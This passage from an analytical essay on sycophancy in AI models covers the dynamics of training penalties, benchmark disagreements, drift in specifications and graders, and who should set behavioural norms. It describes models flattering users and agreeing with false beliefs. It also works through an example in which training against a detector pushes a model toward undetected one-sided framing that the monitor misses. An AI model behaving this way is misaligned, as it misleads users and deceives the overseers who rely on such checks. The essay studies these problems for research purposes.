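For example, suppose half of the starting model's responses agree with a mistaken user, and half of the responses in both the agreeing and non-agreeing groups are clearly written. Raters give one point for agreement and one for clarity. At β = 2, ordinary training raises both agreement and clarity from 50 to 88 percent. The formula gives λ* = 1, and this penalty keeps agreement at 50 percent while clarity still rises to 88 percent. If raters had favored corrections instead, λ* would be zero and the model could become less sycophantic than the starting model.

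The penalty has to keep up with the ratings. If users grow fonder of agreement, the reward for it rises, and recalculating λ* raises the penalty to match. In the two-line model this amounts to setting λ equal to w in every round, which leaves

m(next) = (1 − k)·m

The trait then returns to its original level however large c is. If a developer instead calculated the penalty once and held it constant at w0, the original level would still be an equilibrium, but at c = 3 it would be unstable, and even a small departure from it would grow.

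The protection also depends on the starting model. If each round starts from the previous release, k is 0, so the penalty stops further increases but doesn't reverse earlier ones.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps average agreement at its starting level, though agreement can rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Developers would still have to identify the false beliefs, which is difficult when someone asks for advice about a quarrel.

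Both versions need a detector for agreement, which could be a language model acting as a judge, a small classifier, or a probe on the model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who used such a probe to penalize agreement and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. But a model can also agree by implication or by choosing what to leave out, and training against a detector rewards any agreement the detector misses.

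Suppose 50 percent of the starting model's responses correct the user, 40 percent agree openly and 10 percent agree through one-sided framing. Both kinds of agreement score one point more than corrections, but the detector recognizes only the open kind. At β = 5, the penalty holds open agreement at 40 percent as intended, so a developer who relied on the detector would see no change. However, one-sided framing rises from 10 to 58 percent, and corrections fall from 50 to 2 percent.

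Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty and describe this part of their work as theoretical. They think reducing sycophancy is fairly straightforward with a reliable detector. They leave open whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than cruder penalties do.

### Sycophancy in recent models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had made changes to reduce sycophancy. Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the benchmark of personal advice. Sycophancy rankings also depend on the benchmark. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in when users dispute its factual answers, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

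In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't. Anthropic then trained two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, on synthetic examples, which cut the rate in relationship conversations by about half and also helped in other areas.

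This suggests that a developer can substantially reduce a behavior that users tend to reward. However, Anthropic chose the definition and did the measuring itself, and Ye and colleagues call for independent evaluations of the reductions that both companies claim. It is also unclear from the figures whether the improvement would survive further rounds of training on users' ratings. OpenAI was still correcting the problem in late October 2026, when it updated the version of GPT-6 for free users to make it less flattering.

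The measurements disagree partly because "sycophancy" covers many behaviors. Of the 70 papers on sycophancy that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with openly agreeing with a checkable error. Only five dealt with subtly putting the user's comfort first, such as by withholding unwelcome feedback, and only one with subtly affirming the user's competence, such as by lowering standards.

They also asked 106 experts, mostly academics, to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94 percent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they differed widely on what counts as sycophantic. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On average, the experts rated unwarranted praise 1.74 and deferential language 0.21.

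The experts were much more consistent about subtle support for a user's opinions, such as presenting only the facts on one side, which they considered about as sycophantic as open agreement. Yet Ye and colleagues find that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's document clearly addresses this subtle support, so a detector built from those documents could have the same blind spot as the detector in the example. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that models represent agreement and praise separately and that researchers can adjust each independently, so penalizing one may not change the other.

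### Pressure on the standard

Enforcing a rule against flattery hurts a developer most when users have grown fond of flattery, because a competitor without the rule could attract them. OpenAI's commitment to users' benefit offers limited protection, since OpenAI decides what counts as a benefit. In March 2026, the company announced that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. Such feedback can improve a model, and this update removed needless caveats, but feedback also allows changing tastes to influence the next model.

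If developers relax a penalty as the trait becomes more popular, s is negative. With k = 0.2, g = 0.1 and c = 1, the loop is stable when the penalty is constant. If the developer lowers the penalty by 1.2 for each unit the trait rises (s = −1.2), k + g·s falls to 0.08, which is less than g·c (0.1), and the loop runs away. A specification that follows users' taste can therefore make the loop less stable than a fixed one would.

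Commercial pressure can also discourage flattery. The flattering GPT-4o update embarrassed OpenAI, and legislation may further deter similar releases. A California bill on children's companion chatbots would define a chatbot as excessively sycophantic if it is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Ye and colleagues object that enforcing such a law requires knowing which behaviors cause that harm, and the bill does not identify them.

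OpenAI updated its Model Spec five times between September 2025 and October 2026. The company usually aims for the Spec to describe behavior no more than three months ahead of its current models. When training produces behavior that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI may change either the behavior or the Spec. A standard that stays this close to current behavior could become another reference that shifts a little with each new model.

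So far, the changes that concern sycophancy have mostly added restrictions. The specification is also public, so anyone can compare versions, whereas a gradual change in what raters like is much harder to see. The October 2026 revision is harder to assess because OpenAI adjusted some defaults and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, which could give ratings more influence over tone.

Even if the specification's text stays the same, the model that applies it may change, and a newer grader may have learned from more recent preferences. Suppose a developer sets a growing penalty with s = 2, but the grader measures flattery relative to a norm that shifts by a fraction f of any change in flattery. The effective penalty is then s·(1 − f). With c = 3, k = 0.2 and g = 0.1, the loop is stable only if f is below one-half. At f = 1 the grader detects no increase, however flattering the models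 become.

Guo and Wolfe limit this problem by giving the grader a rubric for each prompt. They checked the rubrics against example responses that people had labeled as compliant or not. Developers could keep a set of labeled examples like this and test every new grader on it. This would reveal changes in grading standards, at least for the kinds of response in the set, but it would not remove a bias that the original labelers shared. The model that Guo and Wolfe used as the grader also scored highest in their test, which may reflect real quality, a preference for its own style, or both.

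### Whose judgment should count

Overriding ratings puts the judgment of a few companies above that of hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI is wary of this. It trains its models to follow instructions rather than decide what is good for society, because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". To avoid paternalism, it also prefers to write instructions as guidelines, which users can override most easily. Some of the people who protested when GPT-4o disappeared may have understood what they were losing and still wanted to keep it.

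Experts can't settle for developers which responses to forbid. Three-quarters of those in Ye and colleagues' survey agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses, but that agreement doesn't resolve the question.

Ratings do not clearly show what users want. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can reward flattery without recognizing it. Someone who picks the more pleasant of two responses also has not necessarily decided how the next model should treat everyone else.

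Explicit overrides are a partial solution. A user who wants praise can ask for it without changing the default for everyone else. To keep these requests from affecting the default through training, developers would have to exclude ratings of the resulting conversations. The user's own taste might still change, but those ratings would not spread the change to other people.

Developers can also ask the public what the rules should be. OpenAI changed parts of the Spec in September 2025 after collecting opinions through a process it calls collective alignment. This gives the rules a broader basis than the judgment of OpenAI's staff alone, but the people OpenAI consults may use ChatGPT, and using it may have shaped their views of how an assistant should behave.

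A specification that never changed would avoid the influence of users' changing expectations, but it would preserve its authors' mistakes. Some revisions are clearly necessary. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI removed guidance it had written for models that did not yet reason step by step. A revision would contribute to runaway escalation if it permitted more flattery because users had come to expect it, but removing outdated guidance does not.
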